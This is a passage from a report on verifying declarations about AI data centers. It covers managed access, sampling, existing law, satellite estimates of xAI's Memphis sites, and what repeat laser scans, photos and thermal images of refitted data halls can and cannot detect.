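An operator that follows the rules may still have good reasons to refuse a visit. A plan that shows cameras, guard posts and locked doors would help a thief or saboteur. Labels on racks can reveal who rents the machines, and the fabric layout shows competitors how a company solved an expensive engineering problem. Some sites run classified government networks. Scher and Thiergart expect political resistance to inspections there, and advise against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities. Scher and colleagues list possible leaks of sensitive information as a drawback of their own treaty.

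Still, a description of the building is much less useful to a rival than information about what runs in it. Baker and colleagues distinguish declaring a cluster from declaring its use, because a competitor could profit directly from stolen model parameters or algorithms but hardly from knowing that a cluster exists. They concede that an enemy could use the declarations to choose military targets, but reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That precedent supports declaring a site's location more than a detailed plan of its doors and cameras.

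One way to protect the plan is to keep it in the building, as at Rokkasho. The draft treaty would also forbid inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a training facility. This would slow analysis, but a secure computer room on site could reduce the delay. Baker and colleagues describe one for testing AI models, in which the inspecting side supplies and runs the computers while the host controls everything that leaves the room. Computers in such a room could also store the reference model of a data hall and compare new scans with it. Inspectors would leave with only a short result, such as a list of rack positions that had changed. A shorter result would reveal less but give the inspectors less evidence if the operator denied a violation.

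Another option is managed access, used in nuclear and chemical-weapons inspections, in which the host may restrict what inspectors see as long as it can show its compliance in some other way. In a data center, the host could escort inspectors along an agreed route, turn off screens and cover customers' names. Owners of centrifuge plants already use fixed routes and covers. The covers must not hide anything on the equipment list. A sheet over a customer's rack is acceptable if inspectors can still count the rack and follow its cables, but a locked room full of racks would defeat the purpose of the visit.

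Random sampling would reduce both the exposure and the disruption, since technicians may have to stop a server before they open it. If inspectors opened 32 of the 320 racks in the example, chosen on the day, the formula used for Rokkasho gives about a 10 percent chance of finding a single altered rack and an 88 percent chance of finding at least one of 20. With 63 altered racks, which hold about 2,000 accelerators, the chance would be over 99 percent. Sampling therefore suits an agreement about thousands of accelerators, but it is far too weak for the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s, where continuous access makes more sense.

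Sampling also tests only the racks on the list. Inspectors could never select an extra rack in an undeclared room, so they would have to check the floor plan and count all the racks before choosing any. Exemptions cause a similar problem. If the operator could exclude 16 racks because they belong to a sensitive customer, inspectors could never examine the 512 accelerators those racks can hold.

### What the law already requires

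The treaty, the international agency and the registers above are all proposals. Existing law covers fragments of the questionnaire, mostly for other purposes.

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 came close to establishing the first step, a declaration. The order, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report the location and total computing power of very large clusters. The initial threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second in one data center, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. Writing in September 2024, Belfield could treat this as an existing requirement on which to build audits and visits, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

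Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when the training of a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations. This duty applies to the model rather than the data center where it was trained. A 2024 EU energy regulation covers more of the building, requiring data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power to report their floor area, installed power and energy use each year. These reports include two of the items in the table, but the regulation is meant to save energy and does not require operators to list their accelerators or describe their fabric.

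American export controls on advanced accelerators have come closest to establishing on-site inspections. In 2024 the Commerce Department created a procedure for giving data centers abroad standing approval to receive controlled chips. Applicants had to disclose information about their security and customers and agree to on-site reviews by American officials. The United States has since changed its chip export rules. The procedure was meant to keep the chips from prohibited users, so an operator could rearrange its halls or join two clusters without defeating that purpose.

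## Colossus in Memphis: added capacity seen from outside the building

Inspectors could check part of a data center's declared power and cooling from outside, because much of that equipment stands outdoors. Colossus 1 is a well-documented example. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set it up in 2024 in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. The building already existed, so most of the visible growth was in the substations, gas turbines, batteries and cooling units around it.

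Christina Krawec, a satellite imagery analyst, examined the site in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026). She previously worked at the IAEA, according to the Federation's *Christina Krawec* profile. Her study draws on the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of large data centers from images, permits and company statements. Krawec contributed to that work, so her findings and Epoch AI's are not independent.

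### Two years of changes in Memphis

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared on the site, and estimates the number of accelerators and their power for each later stage. *Colossus 1 & 2*, a site profile by the research firm Cleanview, adds counts of generators and batteries from satellite images. The table combines these sources with Krawec's study. IT power is the power supplied to servers, storage and network equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. The H200 and B200 are newer Nvidia accelerators than the H100.

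| Date | Accelerators, with Epoch AI's estimate of IT power | Equipment outside |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2024 | None yet | New road, then the first mobile gas generators |
| September 2024 | Equivalent of 100,000 H100s, 139 MW | Gas generators; an 8 MW substation, with one of 150 MW planned |
| February to April 2025 | 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, 278 MW | New substation almost connected; 35 gas turbines |
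| May 2025 | No change | 150 MW of grid power in use and 150 MW more requested; batteries |
| July 2025 | 30,000 B200s added, 340 MW | New permit for 15 permanent turbines |
| September to October 2025 | Estimate falls to 268 MW | Third substation unfinished; cooling towers replacing chillers; 12 turbines |
| February 2026 | Estimate back at 340 MW | Third substation connected; all air-cooled chillers disconnected or gone |
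| June 2026 | No change | Solar panels beside the site |

xAI had its accelerators before it had enough grid power to run them. Epoch AI puts IT power at 278 megawatts in February 2025. Three months later, the local utility was still supplying only 150 megawatts. A data center also needs power for cooling and other equipment, typically 30 to 40 percent on top of its IT power, so running all the accelerators at full load would have taken about 360 to 390 megawatts. Gas turbines had to supply more than half of that. An analyst who looked only at the grid connection would have estimated about 107 megawatts of IT power, well under half of Epoch AI's figure.

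In 2024 the authorities offered xAI permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. Campaigners had hired an aeroplane to take the pictures, although Krawec notes that a satellite could have provided the same count. After public complaints xAI began removing the extra turbines, and by October only 12 were left. The number of accelerators still rose from 200,000 to 230,000, because the grid was taking over the power supply. Anyone estimating computing capacity from the number of turbines would have wrongly concluded that the site was shrinking.

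Krawec calls the 35 turbines a clear violation of the permits. An image can show how many turbines there are, but not which ones need a permit. In Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI generates power for its second Memphis data center, the state regulator exempts trailer-mounted turbines from permits for up to a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center disputes the exemption. The count there was also hard to keep up to date. Groups that sued xAI in April 2026 believed there were 33 turbines, the regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in images from mid-May.

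The September 2025 drop in Epoch AI's estimate is a different kind of false alarm. By then xAI had removed some air-cooled chillers and was installing cooling towers. Epoch AI reports no removal of accelerators, so the estimate probably fell because xAI removed the old cooling before the new cooling was ready. Without advance notice, inspectors could mistake such a replacement for a reduction or an expansion.

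### What each kind of image shows

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of 10 metres, so each pixel covers a square 10 metres wide. They are frequent and detailed enough to follow land clearing and new roofs. Krawec says identifying a data center's power and cooling equipment requires a resolution of 50 centimetres or finer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* recommends 30 centimetres or finer for cooling, because its calculations depend on the number of fans.

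| Feature | Resolution needed | What an analyst looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing, large new buildings, roofs | 10 m | Change between successive images |
| Substations | 50 cm | Open concrete yards with steel frames and transformers |
| Gas turbines and backup generators | 50 cm | Round exhaust stacks on turbines; rows of plain, narrow boxes for generators |
| Cooling towers | 50 cm | Rectangular blocks with a few very large fans |
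| Air-cooled chillers | 30 cm or finer | Boxes with a grid of small fans |

Cooling-tower fans are easier to count in overhead images than chiller fans because they are larger. A cooling-tower fan 5.5 metres across spans 11 pixels at 50-centimetre resolution. If a chiller fan is about 90 centimetres across, it spans fewer than 2 pixels at that resolution and 3 at 30 centimetres, which is barely enough to count it.

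High-resolution images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, so analysts buy few of them. Epoch AI lists five for Colossus 1 over more than two years. Each image can show that something changed since the previous one, but not exactly when. The third substation was still under construction on 19 October 2025, and the next image, from 11 February 2026, showed its cables connected to the building. xAI could have connected it at any time in those 115 days. Epoch AI assumed early November because the utility had expected to supply the extra power that autumn.

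Permits can fill some of these gaps. A data center with diesel generators or gas turbines normally needs an air quality permit, and the application may include blueprints, the number of planned buildings, and the number and capacity of the machines. But permits record plans, which may not match what is on site. Mississippi approved 41 permanent generators for Southaven in March 2026, and by mid-May xAI had installed none of them. Public access to permits also varies between local governments, and even more between countries.

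### From cooling units to accelerators

Because servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, an analyst can estimate IT power from the cooling:

*P = n × c / o*

Here *n* is the number of cooling units, *c* the heat each can remove, and *o* an overhead for the heat they remove from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI derives *c* from each unit's type, size and fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. Dividing *P* by the power per accelerator, including its share of server, network and storage power, gives the number of accelerators.

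Epoch AI gives the example of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers that have two 5.5-metre fans each. Epoch AI's model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 megawatts by a standard industry conversion, so the first step, estimating cooling capacity, works very well here.

The overhead must lie between 1 and the ratio of total power to IT power, which Epoch AI takes as 1.2 for Google. Assuming an overhead of 1.1, IT power is about 191 megawatts. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus imply about 1.39 kilowatts for each Nvidia H100 and 2.07 for each B200. Google designs its own accelerators, but if the building held Nvidia ones, it could run about 138,000 H100s or 92,000 B200s. A B200 can do about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100 on the measure Epoch AI uses, so the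 B200s would provide about 1.7 times as much computing.

Epoch AI estimates that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For this building, that gives a range of 137 to 268 megawatts. If the type of accelerator is also unknown, the building could hold anywhere from 66,000 B200s to 193,000 H100s. Its computing capacity could equal that of anywhere from 98,000 to 328,000 H100s, more than a threefold range.

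The error could be larger still. According to Epoch AI, product specifications allow for a true cooling capacity between half and twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. The model's results fell between 77 and 118 percent of other estimates for the same sites, but Epoch AI had adjusted the model using those same estimates, so the comparison favors the model. Misidentifying the equipment can cause even larger errors. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

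Power equipment offers a second way to estimate capacity. At Colossus 1, Cleanview counts 300 megawatts of grid supply and 12 turbines of about 16.5 megawatts each, for a total of 498 megawatts. Dividing by 1.4, the usual allowance for cooling and other overheads at such a site, gives about 356 megawatts of IT power, close to Epoch AI's figure of 340. If xAI kept the turbines only as a reserve, the grid supply would support 214 megawatts. The total excludes batteries because they store power without generating any. Cleanview's battery figures are also inconsistent, with 119 units and about 120 megawatts in its count but 168 units and 324 megawatts in its timeline for May 2025.

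Part of the grid figure came from the size of the equipment. In an October 2025 image, the third substation looked about as large as the second, which the utility had labelled as 150 megawatts, so Krawec inferred the same capacity. This was not a blind test, because the utility had announced in May that it would supply another 150 megawatts. The utility was supplying 142 megawatts through the second substation, so a substation's rating and its actual load can differ.

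For re-verification, the change in cooling capacity between two images is more reliable than the total. If Google added an eighth tower of the same model in Omaha, capacity would rise by 14 percent even if Epoch AI's figure for each tower were wrong. But one tower can support about 27 megawatts of IT power, or some 13,000 B200s, so an operator making a smaller addition might not need another. Baker and colleagues' scheme concerns clusters of thousands of accelerators, so a violation could fit within the capacity of a single tower.

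### Where images and company statements disagreed

The clearest conflict concerns Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis data center. Musk announced that it had reached 1 gigawatt, but 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that a satellite image from Epoch AI showed only 350 megawatts of cooling capacity. Even double that would have been well short of 1 gigawatt. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the power of the site's accelerator servers at no less than about 830 megawatts, after comparing a company filing with both the cooling and the turbines. By August Epoch AI estimated 946 megawatts of IT power, close to the figure Musk had announced a few months earlier.

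Statements and estimates agree more closely at Colossus 1. In May 2026 Anthropic, another AI developer, said its deal to use the whole site would give it more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 accelerators. Epoch AI estimates 340 megawatts and 230,000 accelerators. The match is weak evidence for the cooling method, however, because Epoch AI took the breakdown of accelerators from Musk's posts on X.

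Images can also help check construction on a newly built site. In April 2025, the developer Khazna said that the steel structures at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates were complete. But an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. Krawec adds that images of exposed foundations may show how many rows of racks a hall will hold, which was not possible in Memphis because the building already existed.

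### The case against satellite images

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because the number, type and power consumption of chips are hard to determine from them. Krawec concedes that images cannot show accelerators inside a building, but replies that they are still valuable for checking visible infrastructure and construction progress, and for roughly estimating capacity.

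Heim and Pilz are right about the number and type of chips. Musk disclosed both for Colossus 1. When a company discloses nothing, Epoch AI usually infers the type from recent chip sales or from the owner, and divides IT power by the power per chip to get the number. Images occasionally help. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI noticed slightly larger chillers on a building of an unchanged design and concluded that it held the same number of servers with newer chips that used more power. The timing of chip sales supported this, but the chillers could have been larger for another reason, such as a wider safety margin.

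Krawec's reply is stronger on power. Cooling equipment and substations do give a usable upper estimate, and several other signs help show whether the equipment is running. In Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, cars at the entrances and coloured streaks caused by the motion of the cooling fans indicate that two buildings are operating. Globaia's (2026) copy of Epoch AI's data describes an image of an Alibaba data center in Zhangbei, China, with snow in the fan openings of some chillers. Warm air would have melted the snow, so those chillers were probably idle.

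Thermal images measure such heat directly. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, a Space.com article, quotes the satellite company SatVu as saying its image showed which chillers and transformers were active. SatVu sells these images, and its newest satellite can resolve details of 3.5 metres, enough to tell a cold row of equipment from a warm one but probably not to measure how hard a single chiller is working. Krawec leaves the use of thermal images at data centers to future research.

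The objection is weaker for a declared facility. Finding an unknown data center is difficult, and Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Inspectors of a declared site would know where to look. They could count the substations, generators and cooling units in each new satellite image, compare the totals with the declaration, and visit if they found equipment the operator had not reported. The IAEA already has a team that analyses satellite images for nuclear safeguards.

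### Additions that leave no outside trace

An operator with spare power and cooling can install more accelerators without changing anything outdoors. Firmus, an Australian company, had 30 chillers on the roof of its Melbourne site in October 2025 and 53 by May 2026. According to Epoch AI's data, 53 is more than enough for its announced 18,400 accelerators, which need 41 megawatts. Each chiller must therefore support at least 0.8 megawatts, or roughly 350 accelerators. If two or three of the 53 are surplus, Firmus could add about a thousand accelerators without changing how the site looks in an image. Operators also have honest reasons to keep spare chillers, such as hot days, breakdowns and later expansion.

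An image would not reveal a swap to newer accelerators either. By Epoch AI's figures for Colossus, the 139 megawatts that ran 100,000 H100s in September 2024 could run about 67,000 B200s, which have the computing capacity of about 170,000 H100s.

Some equipment is out of sight from the start. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, and cables from a substation may run underground. In hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, operators may put whole substations indoors. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, but one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium accelerators. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks use more power. For now, Epoch's cooling model does not cover such buildings, and an inspecting body would have to rely on declared figures, meters or visits.

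Off-site power makes it hard to know where to look for added capacity. The turbines for Colossus 2 stand on the site of an old power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, and medium-voltage lines carry the electricity to the data center in Tennessee. An analyst watching only the Memphis building would miss new turbines in Southaven. An analyst could also credit a data center with power it doesn't use, because a substation next to it may serve a neighbouring factory. A declaration should therefore list every source of power, including those off-site and across a border.

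In a shared building, even a correct estimate of the cooling doesn't show which tenant is using it. xAI rents part of a data center in Atlanta, where documents submitted to a local development authority listed 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 older A100 accelerators. Epoch AI bases its estimate of 17 megawatts on these documents and does not attribute the building's cooling to xAI, because other tenants share it. In its notes for August 2025 and July 2026, Epoch AI recorded no significant change to the building. It would probably have recorded the same if xAI had taken over another tenant's hall.

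## Refitting a data hall: what a repeat scan would show and miss

Satellite images of a site such as Colossus show roughly how much power and cooling it has, but not what equipment is in its halls. Inspectors with access to a hall could scan it and compare the scan with an earlier one, as they do at Onkalo. A refit is a good test of this method because an operator who replaces air-cooled servers with current liquid-cooled racks changes nearly every part of the hall.

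*Integrated Design Principles*, a guide from ASHRAE, a society of heating and cooling engineers, includes a refitted hall in Maui among its case studies but describes it in one sentence. The example below therefore combines ASHRAE's general advice with manufacturers' published equipment specifications.

### Fewer racks, more computing

Suppose the racks in a hall can draw 10 megawatts in total, and before the refit they hold DGX H100 servers, NVIDIA's air-cooled machines with eight H100 accelerators each. One server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment*. A rack of four needs 40.8 kilowatts, so the hall can run 245 racks with 7,840 accelerators. Air cannot remove much more than 40.8 kilowatts of heat from one rack. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) puts the practical limit at roughly 35 kilowatts, and ASHRAE puts it at about 40.

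One replacement is the GB300 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack whose 72 B300 accelerators work as a single unit. Lenovo, which sells it, lists its power as 135 kilowatts, with peaks up to 155. A Schneider Electric design described by Converge Digest allows 142. For the next model, the Vera Rubin NVL72, Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack, and GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* gives a maximum of 240.

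| Hardware in the hall | Power per rack | Racks in 10 MW | Accelerators | Computing, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100, air-cooled | 40.8 kW | 245 | 7,840 | 7,840 |
| DGX B300, air-cooled | 56 kW | 178 | 5,696 | 14,240 |
| GB300 NVL72, liquid-cooled | 135 kW | 74 | 5,328 | 13,320 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, liquid-cooled | 227 kW | 44 | 3,168 | 7,920 to 15,840 |

The last column counts a B300 as 2.5 H100s. This is the ratio Epoch AI's figures give for the B200, an earlier chip of the same Blackwell generation. The range for Vera Rubin assumes each accelerator trains models one to two times as fast as a B200. NVIDIA claims "up to 4x better training performance" than Blackwell, but it is unclear whether this means per rack or per watt.

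With the GB300, the hall loses 70 percent of its racks and a third of its accelerators, but its computing capacity rises by 70 percent. With Vera Rubin, it loses 82 percent of its racks and still matches the old hall's computing capacity, even if the new accelerators are no faster than a B200. In both cases, an inspector who only counted racks would conclude that the operator had shrunk the site.

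Rack counts can also rise when the number of accelerators hasn't changed. NVIDIA's planning guide describes spreading servers across more racks where cooling is weak. Putting two servers in each rack instead of four would turn the 245 racks into 490.

A real hall also needs racks for storage, switches and management. Vertiv's *6x 1.2MW NVIDIA DGX SuperPODs* (2024) describes a 7-megawatt hall built around the GB200 NVL72, the GB300's predecessor. Only 48 of its 108 racks hold accelerators, and these draw 130 kilowatts each. Another 48 racks draw 14 kilowatts each, and the remaining 12 only carry cables. The accelerator racks take about 90 percent of the power, so including support equipment would lower the figures in the table somewhat without changing the comparison. Schneider Electric's *7392 kW, Tier III, ANSI, Chilled Water, Liquid-Cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB200)* puts the same number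 of accelerators, 3,456, in a 7.4-megawatt room. Both designs use 2.0 to 2.1 kilowatts per accelerator, including its share of the support equipment, and an inspector can use that ratio to check a declared total.

The second row of the table is a problem for inspectors because it involves no liquid cooling. The air-cooled DGX B300 server draws about 14.5 kilowatts, according to M Computers' *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and Future Outlook* (2025). NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* puts four of them in a standard rack that draws about 56 kilowatts, well above the limits quoted for air cooling. If the hall's fans and air conditioners could remove that much heat, the operator would gain slightly more computing than with the GB300 and would need no coolant pipes. A hall without the signs of a refit could therefore hold a large, modern cluster.

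### Scanning rows of racks

Survey companies already scan data halls for operators planning a refit. One of them, Arrival 3D, claims an accuracy of 2 to 3 millimetres in *3D Laser Scanning for Data Centers in 2026*, a guide to a service it sells. It also claims that scanning 500 racks takes 6 to 8 hours, compared with 3 to 5 days for staff with tape measures.

The scanning time is plausible. Suppose the 500 racks stand in 20 rows of 25, with 21 aisles and three scanner positions in each aisle. At five minutes per position, the 63 scans take a little over five hours, plus the time to move the tripod. Racks are usually taller than a person, so a scanner in an aisle records little more than the two rows beside it, even if it can capture every visible rack within 130 metres.

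Arrival 3D also claims that most data-center floor plans are 30 to 60 percent inaccurate within a year of opening, but it gives no source and does not explain what the percentage measures. ASHRAE's *Retrofit and Modernization Strategies* supports the general point. It warns that drawings of older data centers are often out of date and that engineers should trace every breaker and pipe before they design a refit. Inspectors would need to do the same before they accepted such drawings as design information.

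Getting into the hall may be harder than scanning it. Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom* reports that some companies refused a tour, others required a non-disclosure agreement, and server halls were typically off-limits anyway.

### What would show up

The table covers a refit from DGX H100 servers to GB300 racks. The first scan predates the refit, and inspectors leave doors and floor tiles closed unless otherwise noted in the table.

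| Part | Change | Laser scan | Photograph | Thermal image | Sign of training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racks | 245 cabinets become 74 wider ones | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the aisles look cooler | No |
| Busways and breakers | Larger feeds, often at a higher voltage | New busways, but not voltage or ratings | Ratings, if the labels are legible | Current, but not voltage | Weak |
| Coolant units and pipes | Liquid takes away 85 to 90 percent of the heat | Only what is above the floor | Only what is above the floor | Warm pipes, if bare | No |
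| Floor | Load per rack roughly triples | A new slab, but perhaps not steel plates | Supports, with tiles lifted | No | No |
| Switches | One per 9 accelerators in NVIDIA's GB200 design | The rack, but not its contents | Yes, with doors open | Whether they are running | Yes |
| Fibre and cable trays | From 32 to 72 training links per rack | Trays and thick bundles, but no count | Ports at the front of the rack | No | Yes |

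An undeclared refit on this scale would be obvious, because the comparison would show changes in nearly every row. After a declared refit, the old scan is useful only for checking the walls, doors and columns. Inspectors would have to compare the hall with its new declaration and make a new reference model. Comparing scans matters most for smaller changes, such as a few added racks or a heavier feed to one row.

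### Racks and the floor beneath them

ASHRAE recommends cabinets at least 750 millimetres wide and 1,200 deep, to make room for coolant pipes and thicker cables. Many older cabinets are 600 millimetres wide. The 150-millimetre difference is about ten times the smallest change a scan could reliably detect in the Onkalo example. A removed rack would usually show up too, because the new scan would record floor that the rack used to hide.

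The arrangement of the racks also changes. ChannelLife describes a Schneider Electric design for Vera Rubin in which groups of accelerator racks stand close together and share central racks for networking, storage and support. A scan would record this layout clearly. The layout suggests a large AI cluster but doesn't show what the cluster is used for.

Density does not settle that either. ASHRAE associates 100 kilowatts or more per rack with training, and says that inference (running a finished model) often needs only a modest refit. But operators also use the same NVIDIA racks for inference, and racks for other work are getting denser. The average rack went from 7 kilowatts in 2021 to 16 in 2025 and 27 in 2026, according to a survey by AFCOM, a data-center association, cited in the vendor Upsite's article *What is Going on with Rack Density?* In Uptime Institute's *2026 Global Data Center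 Survey*, 70 percent of respondents said their data center planned high-density construction or upgrades within a year, most commonly for ordinary business software. A 40-kilowatt rack is no longer unusual, but a 135-kilowatt rack, at five times the 2026 average, still is.

The new racks are also much heavier. Four DGX H100 servers weigh about 520 kilograms without their cabinet, while a loaded liquid-cooled rack can exceed 1,800 kilograms. Many older halls have a raised floor, with removable tiles on metal supports over a space for air and cables. ASHRAE says racks above 1,500 kilograms may require stronger supports or steel plates that spread the load. A scanner standing on the tiles cannot record the supports beneath them. If the operator laid a 10-millimetre plate on top, the change in floor height would be smaller than the 13.5 millimetres in the Onkalo example. Inspectors can find both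 the supports and the plates by lifting a few tiles.

Floor reinforcement is worth looking for because it usually comes before the racks. According to ASHRAE, installers can deploy pre-assembled racks in days, but floors, pipes and power feeds take longer. An inspector who finds a reinforced floor under empty space has grounds to ask what the operator plans to put there.

### Power feeds

Many halls distribute power through busways, long metal housings above the racks with copper or aluminium bars inside. A tap-off box clips onto the busway wherever a rack needs a connection. The power that a three-phase busway can carry is

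*P = √3 × V × I*

where *V* is the voltage between phases and *I* the current in each. At 208 volts, a common voltage in older American halls, a 400-amp busway can carry 144 kilowatts. That is barely enough for one GB300 rack. ASHRAE recommends moving to about 415 volts, at which the same current delivers 288 kilowatts.

If the old busway is rated for twice the voltage, the operator can double its capacity without replacing it. The work would take place at the transformers and breakers, and a scan of the hall would show the same busway in the same position. A thermal camera would not help much, because the busway would be no warmer. Its heating rises roughly with the square of the current, and the current stays the same when power and voltage both double.

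Labels are more informative. Vertiv specifies 60-amp tap-off boxes for accelerator racks and 40-amp boxes for the others. At 415 volts, a 60-amp box can carry 43 kilowatts, or about 35 under the American rule that limits continuous loads to 80 percent. This is just enough for one of the eight 33-kilowatt power units in a GB200 rack. A 30-amp box at 208 volts could supply less than 9 kilowatts continuously, so an inspector who photographed the labels along a row could tell the two designs apart. However, the ratings set only a loose upper limit on a rack's power draw. If each power unit has its own box, the boxes can deliver about 276 kilowatts to a rack that draws 130, since half of them may be reserves.

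Fast energy storage close to the racks, such as large capacitors, can hint at training. ASHRAE recommends it because thousands of accelerators start and stop calculating together during a training run, and chips can briefly draw up to 50 percent more than their rated power. A scan would show storage in separate cabinets, but NVIDIA is now putting it inside the rack. A Vera Rubin NVL72 stores 400 joules per accelerator, or 28.8 kilojoules in all, enough to run the rack for about an eighth of a second. NVIDIA says this removes the need for massive battery packs. It also attributes large swings in demand to inference as well as training, so separate storage is only weak evidence of training.

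### Coolant pipes and heat

Liquid-cooled racks need a coolant distribution unit, which contains pumps and a heat exchanger that keeps the clean liquid in the servers separate from the building's water. Supermicro offers units that stand in the row, units that fit inside the rack, and cabinets that stand beside the rack and release the heat into the room's air. Only a unit inside the rack would escape a scan completely. The pipes are a bigger problem, because ASHRAE advises operators with a raised floor to run them underneath it. It also advises keeping the old air conditioners to remove the heat that the liquid does not, so inspectors should not expect them to disappear.

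A thermal camera would make the new hall appear to use less power than it does. According to Lenovo, a GB300 rack releases 18 kilowatts into the air and 118 into the liquid. The old rack released all of its 40.8 kilowatts into the air. The new rack therefore uses more than three times as much power but warms the aisle less than half as much. Across the hall, the heat going into the air falls from 10 megawatts to about 1.3, while power consumption stays the same. The Vera Rubin rack can be entirely liquid-cooled, so its aisle would look cooler still.

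The camera should point at the pipes instead. ASHRAE gives inlet temperatures of up to 45°C and return temperatures of up to 65°C, which would stand out in a room at 25°C if the pipes are bare. To work out how much heat they carry, inspectors also need the flow. For water,

*Q = 4.2 × F × ΔT*

where *Q* is the heat in kilowatts, *F* the flow in litres per second, and *ΔT* the difference between the return and inlet temperatures. If a rack puts 118 kilowatts into water that warms by 10 degrees, the flow must be 2.8 litres a second. With half the flow and a 20-degree rise, the heat would be the same. A camera can estimate the temperatures, but the flow takes a meter, or data from the operator's pumps.

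A repeat scan would not reveal what the computing is for, because the coolant carries away the same heat whether a rack is training a model or running one.

### Switches and fibre

The network is the best interior evidence of training, because training on thousands of accelerators needs fast links between racks more than any other workload does. NVIDIA (2025) describes a standard cluster of GB200 racks, which shows what an inspector could expect. Each rack has 18 compute trays, which are thin servers with four accelerators each. Each tray has four 400-gigabit links to the training network and separate links for storage and management. The rack therefore has 72 training links, one per accelerator, compared with 32 in a rack of four DGX H100 servers.

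All the network ports are at the front of the racks, so an inspector could photograph them and count how many have a cable in them. A laser scan is much less useful because it records the shape of a cable tray and perhaps the thickness of the bundle inside, but cannot count individual fibres.

The switches stand in three layers. Leaf switches connect to the racks, spine switches connect the leaves within a block of eight racks, and core switches connect the blocks. The number of switches rises in step with the number of accelerators:

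| Accelerators | Leaf | Spine | Core | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,152 | 64 | 48 | 18 | 130 |
| 2,304 | 128 | 96 | 36 | 260 |
| 4,608 | 256 | 192 | 72 | 520 |
| 9,216 | 512 | 384 | 144 | 1,040 |

The core layer matters most to an inspector because it joins blocks of 576 accelerators into a larger cluster. If an operator declared that two blocks work separately, 18 core switches would be hard to explain. An inspector could easily overlook them, though, since each is about 44 millimetres high and all of them would fit in one rack. A scan could show that the rack is new but not what it holds.

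Switches can also arrive before the accelerators they serve. NVIDIA advises customers who buy less than a full block to install the leaf switches and cables for the whole block and leave part of the network idle. This keeps performance consistent, but it also lets the operator add accelerators later without changing the network. Inspectors should therefore ask about idle ports as well as connected ones.

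### Different hardware in the same rack

NVIDIA designs each new rack to fit where the last one stood, because customers want to upgrade without rebuilding. NVIDIA says the GB300 NVL72 and the Vera Rubin NVL72 use the same rack footprint. In a liquid-cooled hall, an operator could replace one with the other without moving the rows, and a repeat scan would show almost no change.

The extra power draw can still reveal this swap. A Vera Rubin rack needs about 1.7 times as much power as a GB300 rack, so a hall whose 74 GB300 racks already used its full supply could run only 44 Vera Rubin racks. The operator would have to remove the other 30 racks or leave them empty or idle, unless it also enlarged the power feeds. But NVIDIA says that operators who plan for a rack's usual power instead of its maximum can fit up to 30 percent more accelerators into the same supply, which would raise the 44 racks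 to as many as 57.

A swap from GB200 to GB300 would be harder to notice. By Vertiv's and Lenovo's figures, power per rack would rise from 130 to 135 kilowatts. In Vertiv's 48-rack hall, that would add 240 kilowatts, or about 3.5 percent, which normal variation in the workload could hide. Introl's *Why the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) Matters*, a vendor's article, claims 1.5 times the AI performance for the newer rack. The gain in training may be much smaller, because the claim appears to rest on low-precision arithmetic, which is mainly useful for running finished models.

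A repeat scan may not even show what type of equipment a rack holds. NVIDIA's full Vera Rubin system has 40 racks, of which only 16 are NVL72 racks. The others hold ordinary processors, storage, switches or chips specialised for inference, and NVIDIA says that all five types share the same power, cooling and mechanical limits. If an operator replaced ten storage or processor racks with NVL72 racks, the number of Rubin accelerators would rise by 63 percent, from 1,152 to 1,872, while the number and position of racks stayed the same. One of the shared rack designs can hold up to 256 Rubin accelerators, so one rack could contain 256 and another with the same outline could contain none.

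The connections inside a rack are just as hard to check from the aisle. In an NVL72, they run through four cable cartridges at the back, which contain 5,000 copper cables in the Vera Rubin version. Lenovo notes that some customers' racks may come without them. Such a rack could look the same from the front, but its 72 accelerators could not work as a single unit.

Links between racks are even easier to change. Moving a fibre from one port to the next shifts a plug by a centimetre or two among hundreds of similar cables. An operator can also separate or join parts of a network through the switches' settings, without moving anything. As at Fordow, the same machines would then be connected differently, but in a data hall there might be no physical change, such as a new pipe, for a scan to find.

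### Checks that do not depend on shape

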